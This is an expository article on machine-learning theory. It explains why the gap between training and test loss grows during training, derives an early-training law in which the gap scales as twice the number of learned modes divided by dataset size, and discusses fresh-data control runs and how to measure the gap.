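# The gap between training and test loss over training time, and why more data delays overfitting

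## What the gap is and how to measure it during training

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, such as a photograph with its label or a stretch of text with the word that follows it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to bring its outputs closer to the targets. A loss function measures the remaining error. For numerical targets, the loss is usually the squared difference between output and target. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one). The training loss is the average loss over the training set, and the test loss is the average over examples from the same source that were not used for training.

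The training loss and test loss start out roughly equal because an untrained model has not been fitted to either set. They diverge because the algorithm lowers the training loss directly, but lowers the test loss only to the extent that the training examples resemble the rest of the source. The gap is the test loss minus the training loss at the same moment of training. It grows mainly because the algorithm goes over the same examples repeatedly; one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A team with plenty of data can stop after one epoch and largely avoid the problem, but a team that is short of data needs to know how large the gap will become, when it will start to do harm, and how long additional data would delay that. The answers depend above all on the dataset size P, the number of distinct training examples (for a language model, distinct tokens), and on the model size N,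 the number of trainable parameters.

Overfitting means that a model adapts to chance features of its training set. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026) fits models, including neural networks with six hidden units, to 192 weighings of seeds soaking up water. It holds out 38 weighings, trains on the rest, and repeats this over twelve splits. A single weighing scatters by about 0.131 g around the true mean. This scatter is label noise, which no function of the input can predict, so even a perfect model would have a test error of that size.

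At the end of training the networks had a training error of 0.128 g and a test error of 0.142 g. This gap of 0.014 g does not by itself prove damage. Plain averages of the training weighings would have a training error of only 0.107 g, because each weighing is included in the average it is compared with. The sign of damage is a rise in test error, which was lowest after 500 steps and about 4 mg (3%) higher at step 20,000. That rise had a standard deviation of 6 mg across splits, so someone using only one split could easily have missed it.

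### Modes: why some parts of a target take longer to learn

At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. The training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the limit of very small steps, the parameters follow a smooth curve called gradient flow, which we can solve for by hand when the model is linear and the loss is squared error.

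Suppose the output is a weighted sum of features ψ₁(x), ψ₂(x) and so on, uncorrelated with one another across the data. Let the eigenvalue λₖ be the average of ψₖ², and let vₖ be the distance between the ideal weight on feature k and the current weight. With σ² for the variance of the label noise,

test loss = σ² + Σₖ λₖvₖ²

With unlimited data, the slope of half this loss in direction k is λₖvₖ, so vₖ shrinks at that rate and

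vₖ(t) = vₖ(0) · exp(−λₖt)

No direction interferes with any other. Each one is a mode, and its eigenvalue sets its speed: a mode with eigenvalue 1 loses 63% of its error in one unit of training time, and a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 needs a hundred units for the same progress. (Its contribution to the loss, which goes with the square, falls twice as fast.)

The losses over a long run therefore depend on how the eigenvalues and the target are spread over the modes. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) describes both with power laws. It studies a random-feature model, which is linear in fixed random projections of the data and simple enough to solve exactly. The k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−b), where b is the spectral exponent. The k-th mode's share of the target, λₖ times the square of its ideal weight, is proportional to k^(−a), where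 a is the task exponent. Mode k then takes about k^b time to learn, so by time t the model has learned about the first t^(1/b) modes. The loss from the remaining modes is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b).

Bordelon and colleagues use a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 in their simulations. With these values and a first eigenvalue of 1, the first mode holds 38% of the target and the first ten hold 76%. Learning the tenth mode takes a time of about 18, the hundredth about 320, and the thousandth about 5,600. By t = 1,000 the model has learned about 250 modes, which hold 95% of the target, and each further tenfold increase in training time cuts the unlearned part to 40% of what it was. A smoother count of the modes learned, d(t), sums 1 − exp(−λₖt) over all modes, so it counts partly learned modes as fractions. At t = 1,000 it is about 1,150, because many weak modes are each slightly learned, but it grows with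 the same power of t as the simpler count.

Measured spectra roughly follow a power law, though the exponents vary with how and where they are measured. For the pixels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports a slope of −1.35 over ranks 11 to 200. The spectrum is almost perfectly straight on logarithmic axes over that range, but fitting other ranges gives different slopes. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds a rough power law for photographs of faces and patches of ImageNet images too. Inside transformers, the networks behind language models, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of around 1.2 to 1.3, which increase with depth and drift downward during training.

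Learning speed depends on the spectrum of the features the model uses, which can differ a good deal from the spectrum of the raw input. For a linearised image network, Bordelon and colleagues measured b = 2.0 and a task exponent of about 1.15. At those values, training ten times as long removes only 16% of the remaining reducible loss. Networks that were free to change their features during training improved faster than this. The exponents are a decent first description of a real network, but they shouldn't be relied on for much more.

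### Three events that people call overfitting

A finite training set changes the calculation in two ways. The speeds now come from the eigenvalues μₖ of the sample, which differ from those of the source, and the noise in the targets moves the bottom of the training loss away from the ideal weights. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked this out for a linear model with random inputs. Let the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, let the true weights have variance s, start the model's weights at zero, and take as many examples as weights. Rewritten for training time as defined above, their formulas become

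test loss = σ² + Σₖ s·exp(−2μₖt) + Σₖ (σ²/(Pμₖ))·(1 − exp(−μₖt))²

training loss = Σₖ (μₖs + σ²/P)·exp(−2μₖt)

In the test loss, the first sum comes from signal the model has not yet learned, and the second comes from noise it has already fit. The noise raises the test loss most in the modes with the smallest eigenvalues. The model also learns these modes most slowly, so the increase comes late in training.

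The smallest interesting case has two weights and two examples. The examples are equally long and point in directions 26 degrees apart, so the sample eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, although both are 1 in the source. The table below shows the losses for s = 0.5 and σ² = 0.2. Its last column is the loss of the same model when every step uses new data.

| Training time t | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Test loss on fresh data |
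|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 |

The gap opens immediately and is already 0.17 at t = 0.1. The test loss is then still within 0.02 of the fresh-data run, so nearly all of the early gap comes from the training loss being lower than the loss on fresh data. The test loss keeps improving until t is about 4, then rises and eventually exceeds its starting value.

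In this example the test loss falls and then rises, but a gap between training and test loss can open even if the test loss never rises. Without label noise (σ² = 0), the gap still grows to 0.36 at t = 1, but the test loss falls all the way to zero.

The test loss can also stop falling and stay flat. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods*, proved this for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Suppose the inputs have a large number of coordinates, d, and the training set has P examples, with P between d and d². Once the training time t is well past d, the model has learned the linear part of the target, and while t is still well below P, the training loss, the test loss and the loss of a fresh-data run all agree. When t passes P, the training loss drops to zero while the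 other two stay where they were. After t passes d², the fresh-data run learns the quadratic part of the target and its loss falls further, but the test loss of the ordinary run remains flat. All this holds even with noisy targets, where the model fits every noisy training point yet stays close, on average over inputs, to a model that never saw those points. The result is for very large d, and the steps blur when d is modest.

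So a statement that a model "started overfitting at step 5,000" needs to define overfitting. The onset time is when the gap passes a stated fraction of the loss, and the optimal stopping time is when the test loss is lowest. In the two-weight example, the gap reaches 10% of the test loss at t ≈ 0.06, less than a sixtieth of the optimal stopping time.

The measured onset of overfitting depends on the reference loss as well as the percentage chosen. For models that read heart traces, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) defines the extent of overfitting as the percentage by which validation loss exceeds the loss a model of the same size would reach with infinite data, and gives 10% as an example tolerance. A similar test against the fresh-data column above, at equal training time, puts the onset at t ≈ 0.27. This is still early, but more than four times later than the onset measured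 by the gap between training and test loss.

### Taking the measurements

The test loss is only trustworthy if nobody has used it to make choices. Choosing the best of twenty learning rates by their loss on a given set partly selects for luck on that set, and so does choosing the best stopping step. The usual remedy is to hold out a validation set for tuning and stopping, and a separate test set for the final measurement. Duplicates between the training and test sets can also make the test loss misleading. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, a study of language models trained on repeated data, Chai and Xiong (2026) removed every training window that exactly matched a test window and chose their recipes on separate development sets.

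The training loss is easier to get wrong than the test loss because the figure that training programs print is rarely the right one to compare with the test loss. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off random units, or with augmentation, which crops and flips the images at random. Both usually raise the loss during training, and programs normally turn both off for testing. The printed figure may also be an average over an epoch in which the weights were still improving. Each of these makes the training loss look too high and the gap too small, sometimes negative. Evaluating the same saved model on the held-out set and on a fixed random sample of the training set of about the same size, with dropout and augmentation off, avoids these problems.

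For a large language model, a version that takes less compute is often enough. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, trained models of 3 billion parameters on datasets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens, holding out a tenth of each. Every run processed 2 billion tokens in total. They measured the gap as the validation loss minus the training loss averaged over 14 neighbouring steps, which together cover about as many tokens as one validation batch (2.6 million). To date the overfitting, they flagged the first step at which the validation loss, averaged over five steps, was at least 2% above its lowest value so far. By that rule, two of the five runs with the Adam optimiser and three of the five with Muon overfitted. The flagged step was essentially the same as the minimum of the curve, which they attribute to the large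 validation batch keeping noise low. The rule dates the rise in validation loss but doesn't show when the gap began to open.

Interpreting a small difference in loss requires an estimate of the noise between runs. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the training of a 124-million-parameter language model, changing only the random starting weights, and the loss curves differed by 0.011 on average. Changing only the order of the data gave a difference of 0.016. A loss difference of 0.01 between two single runs is therefore little evidence of a real effect.

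### The control run on fresh data

The gap combines how well the model has fitted its training set with how much worse it does on new data because the training set was finite. A control run, which uses the same model and settings but draws new examples at every step, isolates the second effect. Such a run cannot overtrain, as Advani and Saxe point out, because each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the true loss. The control run can also expose errors, because training loss measured on a batch before the model trains on it equals test loss in expectation. A steady difference between the two means that the measurement is wrong or that the training and test data come from different sources.

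*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) uses this comparison to analyse generalisation. It splits an ordinary network's test error into the test error of its fresh-data twin at the same step and the difference between the two, called the bootstrap error. Both runs use the same architecture, learning-rate schedule, batch size and augmentation.

A network that trains on 50,000 images for 100 epochs needs a twin trained on 5 million different images, far more than CIFAR-10 contains. "The Deep Bootstrap Framework" therefore used CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million synthetic images drawn from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by a classifier with 98.5% accuracy. These images are close to the originals, since a network trained on 50,000 of them classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The paper also used 155,000 real photographs of hunting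 dogs and birds from ImageNet. For that task, the ordinary networks trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs, while the twins trained on the full set for fewer than 8 epochs, which only approximates fresh data.

On CIFAR-5m, the ordinary networks ended training with test error only slightly higher than that of their twins, which had seen a hundred times as many distinct images. This held for convolutional networks, fully connected networks and a vision transformer, and across three learning rates. It also held for 500 randomly generated architectures with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, where the two test errors were often within 3 percentage points. The gap between training and test error could still be large. The early rows of the two-weight table show the same pattern, as does the middle stage that Ghosh and colleagues describe.

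When Nakkiran and colleagues varied P, they found that the bootstrap error shrank with more data. The larger effect was on timing. A network with more training images took longer to fit them, and until it had, it kept improving nearly in step with its twin. In these experiments, more data delayed overfitting in the sense that it lengthened this period.

Two conditions on the result matter to anyone working with losses. Both runs stopped once the ordinary network's training error fell to 1%, because after that the network barely changes while its twin keeps improving. The comparison also used "soft error", which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. The test losses of the same networks and their twins diverged drastically. A network trained to convergence on a fixed dataset develops larger and larger weights and becomes more and more confident. The logarithm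 in the loss makes the penalty for a confident mistake unbounded, whereas soft error cannot exceed 1. Test loss can therefore climb while accuracy holds steady, without either measurement being wrong.

The bootstrap error isn't always small, either. It was larger with few examples and without augmentation. In a linear regression with 1,000 weights and 20 examples, where the model could in principle represent the target exactly, the twin did far better than the ordinary run. When the target was instead the sign of a linear function, which no linear model can match, the two runs performed similarly even as the gap between training and test loss grew. The twin probably soon learns all that a linear model can about this target.

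For language models, the control is often easier to set up because one can start with a large corpus and restrict it. Shehper and Vaswani train on a 100-billion-token dataset with a budget of 2 billion tokens, so almost nothing repeats, and they use this run as the baseline for the smaller datasets. Chai and Xiong use two baselines. One trains on as many tokens as the repeated run but uses only fresh data, and the difference in final loss shows how much repetition hurts. The other makes a single pass over the same small dataset, which shows whether the extra epochs helped at all. They lower the learning rate to its final value over the planned length of each run, so they compare finished runs. Comparing runs at every step, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, requires both to follow the same learning-rate schedule, because otherwise a drop in loss caused by a falling learning rate can look like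 an effect of the data.

### What "later" means: steps, epochs and training time

More data delays overfitting, but the size of the delay, and even its direction, depends on whether training time is measured in steps or epochs. The number of epochs is the number of steps times the batch size, divided by the number of training examples, P. Suppose that doubling P moves the optimal stopping point from step 1,000 to step 1,500, with batch size and learning rate unchanged. The stopping point then comes 50% later in steps but 25% earlier in epochs.

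*TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private data, lists the epoch with the lowest validation loss for training sets of different sizes. On a collection of essays, that epoch stayed at 1 to 2 for one of the models at every size, so the best step came later in proportion to the size of the training set. On a set of records about applicants, it rose from about 3 with 50 examples to between 7 and 11 with 2,198, which is more than a hundred times later when counted in examples processed. On a collection of medical cases it fell, for one model from 8 with the smallest sets to 1 with the large ones. A reader who looked only at epochs would conclude that more data has no effect on overfitting, delays it or hastens it, depending on the dataset.

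The number of epochs is also an unreliable warning sign of overfitting across different training jobs. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) reports that the test loss of GPT-2 language models was still close to their training loss after about 30 epochs on web text, while an image network was clearly overfitting after 50 epochs on CIFAR-10.

In the theory above, training time t is the sum of the learning rate over the steps, though in Advani and Saxe's own formulas t counts epochs. The difference between t and the step count matters most when the learning rate changes during the run, as it nearly always does. A cosine schedule that decays to zero, a common choice, reaches 82% of its total t by the halfway step, so two events many steps apart near the end of a run may be almost simultaneous in t. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue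 that this sum, which they call intrinsic time, tracks progress better than the step count. A law based on intrinsic time fitted the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

Accumulated learning rate is still an imperfect measure of training progress. The law of Li and colleagues has a separate term for the randomness of small batches, which depends on the learning rate relative to the batch size. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tested that dependence by continuing one saved model on several schedules to the same accumulated learning rate. The faster the batch size grew relative to the learning rate, the lower the validation loss. The size of the weights matters too. Liu and colleagues found that loss curves coincide when runs share the same learning rate divided by the norm of the weights, and that a law fitted with the plain learning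 rate made errors almost 13 times larger when they applied it to a method that fixes the norm. A control run with the same schedule, batch size and weight decay as the main run avoids most of these problems. Comparisons between runs with different recipes do not, so it helps to log the learning rate, batch size and weight norm along with the losses.

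## Predicting the gap early in training: why it is proportional to 1/P

Early in training, the gap comes from the effect that each training example has on the model's output at its own input. An update moves the model towards the targets of the examples it uses, so the loss falls slightly more on those examples than on other examples. Gradient descent on the average loss over P examples gives each example a weight of 1/P, so doubling the dataset halves the effect of each example on its own output. To predict the gap, we need to know how these effects add up over a run, which Bordelon and colleagues worked out exactly for the random-feature model.

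### The random-feature model

As before, the data have uncorrelated features ψₖ(x) with eigenvalues λₖ, and the target is a weighted sum of these features plus label noise of variance σ². The random-feature model cannot adjust the weight on each feature separately. It has N trainable weights wⱼ, each attached to a fixed random mixture of the features:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(x), with φⱼ(x) = Σₖ Aⱼₖψₖ(x)

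The numbers Aⱼₖ are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and stay fixed during training. When N is small, the model cannot change its effective weight on one feature without also changing its effective weights on others. As N grows, these unwanted changes average out and the model behaves like the ordinary linear model of the previous section.

The construction represents a neural network whose parameters change so little that its output is nearly linear in them. Such a network's features are a distorted version of those of an infinitely wide network. Bordelon and colleagues use independent random mixtures because these make the model solvable. The form of the mixing in a real network is generally unknown.

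Let vₖ be the ideal weight on feature k minus the model's effective weight, and let the residual r on an example be its target minus the model's output. Under gradient flow,

dv/dt = −(AᵀA/N) · (1/P) Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ)rᵢ

where i runs over the training examples. With an unlimited dataset and an unlimited model, the right-hand side reduces to −λₖvₖ for each mode, which gives the exponential learning curves described earlier. A finite dataset and a finite model each add randomness to this equation. The difficulty is that the same random examples and the same random mixtures act at every moment of training. After the first update, the weights already depend on the examples, so we can no longer treat the two as independent.

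### How an example affects its own residual

Dynamical mean-field theory handles this dependence by replacing a large random system with a few equations for its average behavior over time. One way to derive them is to work out what changes when one more example is added to the training set.

Let r(t) be the residual on the new example, and let u(t) be the residual the model would have at the same point if it had never trained on it. During a short interval ds around time s, the example adds (1/P)·ψₖ·r(s)·ds to the weight on feature k. The other examples then gradually undo this change, because it makes the model fit them less well. In mode k, a fraction exp(−λₖ(t−s)) of the change is left at time t. Multiplying what is left by ψₖ and summing over the modes gives its effect on the output at the example's own input. If many modes contribute, we can replace ψₖ² in this sum by its average, λₖ.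 The result is

r(t) = u(t) − (1/P) ∫₀ᵗ K(t−s) r(s) ds, with K(τ) = Σₖ λₖ exp(−λₖτ)

The residual on a training example therefore equals the residual on an unseen point, minus the lasting effect of the example's own past updates, each weighted by 1/P. K is the strength of that effect after a delay τ. For eigenvalues λₖ = 1/k², K starts at 1.64 and falls to about 0.09 after 100 units of training time. The effect of an update fades quickly in the strong modes and slowly in the weak ones.

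Label noise is especially effective in this process because the noise in an example's target never changes. Every update from that example pushes the output in the same direction, so the effects add up. If a residual changed sign during training, its later updates would partly cancel the earlier ones.

The equation also shows why a control run on fresh data has no gap when its training loss is measured on each batch before the update. In such a run, no earlier update has used the examples in the batch. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) apply the same method to training with new data at every step and find that the term for the data's effect on its own residuals disappears.

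To complete the theory, we need two kinds of averaged quantity, correlation functions and response functions. A correlation function compares residuals at two times. C₁(t,s) is the product of the residuals at times t and s, averaged over training examples, so C₁(t,t) is the training loss. C₀(t,s) is the same average over new inputs, without their label noise, so the test loss is C₀(t,t) + σ². A response function measures how much a small disturbance at time s changes the system at time t. K is the negative of a response function, and Bordelon and colleagues write it as −R₀,₂.

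The exponential form of K given above holds when P and N are both large compared with the number of modes learned. In general, finite data and finite width change the speed at which the other examples undo a disturbance. Two further response functions, R₁ for the data and R₃ for the random mixtures, describe this change. As functions of frequency ω, they satisfy

R₁ = 1 − (1/P) Σₖ λₖR₁R₃/(iω + λₖR₁R₃)

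R₃ = 1 − (1/N) Σₖ λₖR₁R₃/(iω + λₖR₁R₃)

High frequencies describe the start of training and low frequencies describe the end. At frequency ω, the sum is roughly the number of modes with eigenvalues larger than ω, which are the modes the model learns within a time 1/ω. As long as this number is small compared with P and N, both functions stay close to 1 and the simple form of K is accurate.

### The exact formula for the gap

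The gap now follows in one step. Moving the integral to the other side gives u(t) = r(t) + (1/P)∫K(t−s)r(s)ds. The average of u² is the test loss and the average of r² is the training loss, so squaring and averaging gives

gap(t) = (2/P) ∫₀ᵗ K(t−s) C₁(t,s) ds + (1/P²) ∫₀ᵗ∫₀ᵗ K(t−s) K(t−s′) C₁(s,s′) ds ds′

This is Bordelon and colleagues' exact formula for a large system if K is the full response function. The first term multiplies the current residual by the accumulated effect of past updates, and the second squares that effect. Early in training, the accumulated effect is small compared with the residual, so the second term is negligible and the gap is proportional to 1/P.

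The width N affects the gap only through K and C₁. At early times, a finite N changes K by a relative amount of order 1/N, which changes the gap by an amount of order 1/(PN). Two models of different widths, both wide enough, should therefore have nearly the same early gap when trained on the same data.

### Counting the modes learned

The first term becomes simple when label noise makes up most of the residual. The residuals then hardly change over time, so C₁(t,s) stays close to σ², which is also close to the loss. Only the integral of K remains, and each mode contributes

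∫₀ᵗ λₖ exp(−λₖ(t−s)) ds = 1 − exp(−λₖt)

The sum of these contributions is d(t), the number of modes learned. The early law is therefore

gap / loss ≈ 2d(t)/P

By time t, each example has moved the output at its own input a fraction d(t)/P of the way to its noisy target. This multiplies the residual by 1 − d(t)/P and reduces its square by a fraction of about 2d(t)/P, which explains the factor of 2.

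For power-law eigenvalues λₖ = k^(−b), we can replace the sum by an integral over k. Substituting z = t·k^(−b) and integrating by parts gives

d(t) ≈ Γ(1 − 1/b) · t^(1/b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The integral overestimates the sum by about half a mode, which soon ceases to matter.

When b = 2, the number of modes learned is about √(πt), because Γ(1/2) = √π, and the gap reaches 10% of the loss when 2√(πt)/P = 0.1. This happens at 50 modes, near t = 800, for P = 1,000, and at 100 modes, near t = 3,200, for P = 2,000. Doubling the data halves the gap at any given training time and quadruples the time the gap takes to reach a given fraction of the loss, because learning twice as many modes takes four times as long. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, that is four times as many steps and twice as many epochs.

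The result depends strongly on the spectrum. With b = 1.25, Γ(1 − 1/b) is 4.6 and the exponent of t is 0.8. The gap then reaches 10% near t = 20 for P = 1,000 and near t = 47 for P = 2,000, because each of the many slightly learned modes adds to it. Predicting an onset time from a spectrum therefore requires good estimates of b and of the overall scale of the eigenvalues, which these examples set by making the largest eigenvalue 1.

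Extrapolating from a smaller run requires less information. If a model has a gap of 4% at some training time on 10,000 examples, the law predicts a gap of 2% at the same training time on 20,000 examples from the same source, regardless of the spectrum. The gap should grow as t^(1/b), so its growth within one run also gives a rough estimate of b. A tenfold increase in training time multiplies the gap by about 3.2 if b = 2, and about 6.3 if b = 1.25.

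Both uses must allow for chance. The law describes the average over many possible training sets, and Bordelon and colleagues note that the variance between random draws shrinks only in proportion to 1/P + 1/N. If the residuals are normally distributed, the average squared residual of 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of 4.5% before training, which is larger than the 3.4% gap predicted at t = 100 in the b = 2 example. Most of the resulting offset between test and training loss persists through early training, so subtracting its value at t = 0 removes much of it.

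#### What changes when the residual contains signal

Part of the residual is usually signal that the model has not learned yet. The residuals that drove past updates were therefore larger than the current one, which makes the gap somewhat larger relative to the current loss. For a power-law task with no label noise, C₁(t,s) is proportional to (t+s)^(−(a−1)/b), where a is the task exponent, so it exceeds the current loss by a factor of at most 2^((a−1)/b).

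The factor is 1.32 for the exponents in the simulations of Bordelon and colleagues (a = 1.5, b = 1.25) and 1.05 for those they measured on a linearised image network (a ≈ 1.15, b = 2.0). In the second case, the formula 2d(t)/P would be at most about 5% too low, even without label noise. The error is small because most of the remaining signal lies in modes so weak that they barely change during the run, and their contribution to an example's target behaves like noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan make the same point about spectra that fall in large steps, where the later groups of modes act as extra label noise while the model is learning an earlier group.

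#### What changes with minibatches

Gradient flow uses every example at every moment, whereas practical training visits each example once per epoch. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) extends the theory to minibatches that come in the same order every epoch. The residual on an example then depends on its own past only through earlier visits to its minibatch. Each visit is weighted by the learning rate divided by the batch size B. Visits are P/B steps apart, so the average weight per step is the learning rate divided by P, which is 1/P per unit of training time, as in gradient flow.

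The measured gap depends on when the training loss is recorded. During the first epoch, the loss on each batch just before its update shows no gap, as in a control run on fresh data. If the same model is evaluated on all its training examples at the end of that epoch, there is already a gap, because it has trained on them all. The difference between the two measurements shrinks only slowly with further epochs. For b = 2 and small learning rates, the loss recorded just before each batch's fifth visit shows about 70% of the gap that a separate evaluation on the whole training set would show after four epochs.

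### The same law in classical statistics

Statisticians knew a version of this law long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces it to Bradley Efron, who in 1986 used the word "optimism" for the amount by which training error underestimates prediction error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the central result as

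optimism = 2σ² · (effective degrees of freedom) / P

The effective degrees of freedom are the covariance between each training example's target and the model's output at that example, summed over all training examples and divided by σ². They equal p in ordinary least squares with p linearly independent features and at least p examples.

To prove this, we keep the training inputs and draw new noise for every target. The old and new targets are equally noisy, but the model's output is correlated only with the old noise. When we expand the two squared errors and subtract their averages, everything cancels except twice the covariance between the model's output and the old noise. Patil and colleagues describe this covariance as the "self-influence" of each target on its own fitted value, which the integral of K measures.

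A linear model trained by gradient flow from zero has Σₖ(1 − exp(−μₖt)) effective degrees of freedom at time t, where the μₖ are the eigenvalues of the training sample. This sum is d(t) with the sample's eigenvalues in place of the source's. Early stopping therefore limits the effective number of parameters even when the actual number is huge.

Efron's result requires no assumption about the fitting procedure, so it covers a neural network trained on squared error with independent label noise. Only the simple formula for d(t) requires a linear model. For normally distributed noise, the degrees of freedom also equal the expected sum of each output's derivative with respect to its own target. One could estimate them for a network by slightly changing some targets, retraining, and measuring how much the corresponding outputs change.

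The classical result has one important limitation: it compares the training loss with the error on new targets at the old inputs. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) separates this setting from the one that matters in machine learning, where the inputs are new as well. At new inputs, a fitted model varies more from one training set to another than it does at the inputs it was fitted to. For least squares with d normally distributed features, Patil and colleagues give the gap at new inputs as

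σ² · (d/P + d/(P − d − 1))

With P = 1,000 and d = 50, this is 0.103σ², compared with 0.100σ² from the simple law. With d = 100 it is 0.211σ² compared with 0.200σ², and with d = 500 it is 1.50σ² compared with 1.00σ². The simple law is therefore accurate to within about 6% when d is at most a tenth of P, but it is a third too low when d is half of P.

### Why an open gap is not yet damage

In the two-weight example, nearly all of the early gap came from a lower training loss. For any mode k, the proportions depend on q = 1 − exp(−λₖt), the fraction of the mode that the model has learned. The label noise in a finite training set shifts the weight on that mode away from its ideal value, which raises the test loss by σ²q²/P and lowers the training loss by σ²(2q − q²)/P. The gap is the sum of these two changes, 2σ²q/P. When the mode is fully learned, the two changes are equal. When it is 10% learned,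 it contributes 0.20σ²/P to the gap, of which only 0.01σ²/P comes from the higher test loss.

The table shows the totals over all modes for b = 2 and P = 1,000, to leading order in 1/P, as percentages of the noise variance. For P = 2,000, every percentage would be half as large.

| Training time t | Modes learned d(t) | Gap | Fall in training loss due to noise | Rise in test loss due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
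| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.032% | 0.031% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0% | 0.74% | 0.28% |
| 100 | 17 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 800 | 50 | 9.9% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| 3,200 | 100 | 20% | 14% | 5.8% |

At the very start of training, q is close to λₖt, so the gap grows in proportion to t and the harm in proportion to t². Between t = 0.1 and t = 1, by which time the strongest modes are beginning to saturate, the gap grows about 8-fold and the harm about 47-fold.

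The harm has no part linear in t because the first update follows the average slope over the training set, which is an unbiased estimate of the true slope. On average, the update therefore improves the test loss as much as one based on unlimited data would. The random error in the slope moves the weights a distance proportional to t in directions that do not help on new data. These directions are unrelated to the remaining signal, so the movement raises the test loss in proportion to the square of the distance. However, the same movement lowers the training loss immediately, because it fits the noise that produced it.

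Limited data also slows the learning of the signal, and this effect is quadratic at first too. Bordelon and colleagues calculate how much of mode k remains unlearned on average. With unlimited data and width, the fraction is exp(−λₖt). With finite data and width, it is larger by approximately

(1/P + 1/N) · (c/λₖ) · (1 − exp(−λₖt) − λₖt·exp(−λₖt))

where c is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For small t this equals (1/P + 1/N)·cλₖt²/2. The roles of P and N are symmetric here, unlike in the gap. A narrow model also learns more slowly, but this slowdown raises the training and test losses together, so the gap does not reveal it.

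The quadratic phase ends once t is comparable to 1/λ₁, the time needed to learn the strongest mode. After that, the rise in test loss due to noise settles at a constant share of the gap, 1 − 2^(1/b)/2. That is 29% for b = 2 and 13% for b = 1.25, where more of the gap comes from modes that the model has barely learned. The test loss may still be falling, since the model continues to learn signal while it fits noise. In the b = 2 example, label noise has added 2.9% to the test loss by t = 800. Whether training should have stopped by then depends on how much signal the model was still learning, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap.

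### Simulations of the 1/P law

Bordelon and colleagues compared their equations with direct simulations of the random-feature model at various values of P. Early in training, the difference between the test loss and its value with unlimited data shrank in proportion to 1/P, as predicted. Late in training, it followed a slower power law that depends on the task. They also plotted training and test loss for several dataset sizes, and the two curves separated gradually, and later when P was larger. They checked the exponent on the difference in test loss rather than on the gap between training and test loss. The evidence for the gap is that the predicted curves match the simulated ones.

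Two later papers tested the method in other settings. Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated linear regression with 1,000 features of equal strength, on datasets with fewer and with more than 1,000 examples, and the predicted loss curves matched the simulations. Yang and colleagues simulated minibatch training over many epochs while varying the width, the batch size, the spectral exponent and the number of models in an ensemble, and their theory tracked the simulated losses in each case. They also proved that, for a fixed number of features and steps and a small enough learning rate, the theory's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N + 1/√B, apart from logarithmic factors.

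These simulations draw their data from the model that the theory assumes, so they test the averaging mathematics but not whether it applies to real networks. The argument that adds one example at a time doesn't require normally distributed features, only enough independent contributions for sums to stay close to their averages. It also requires the features to stay fixed during training, because if they change, the eigenvalues change too, and d(t) can no longer be calculated from the initial spectrum.

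### Where the approximation fails

The early law fails when d(t) becomes comparable to P. The model then has enough learned modes to fit a large part of every target, including the noise, and its residuals are much smaller on the training examples than on unseen points. The second term of the exact formula is no longer negligible. R₁ also falls well below 1, because examples that the model already fits do little to undo a disturbance.

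For power-law eigenvalues, Bordelon and Pehlevan say the early regime covers training times t well below P^b. This scales correctly with P, but the constant factor can matter. With b = 2 and P = 1,000, P^b is 1,000,000 and the formula for d(t) reaches P at about t = 318,000. With b = 1.25 and the same P, P^b is about 5,600 and d(t) reaches P at t = 840. Checking whether d(t) is below about a tenth of P is safer than comparing t with P^b. When label noise makes up most of the residual, the law is reliable until the measured gap reaches about 20% of the loss.

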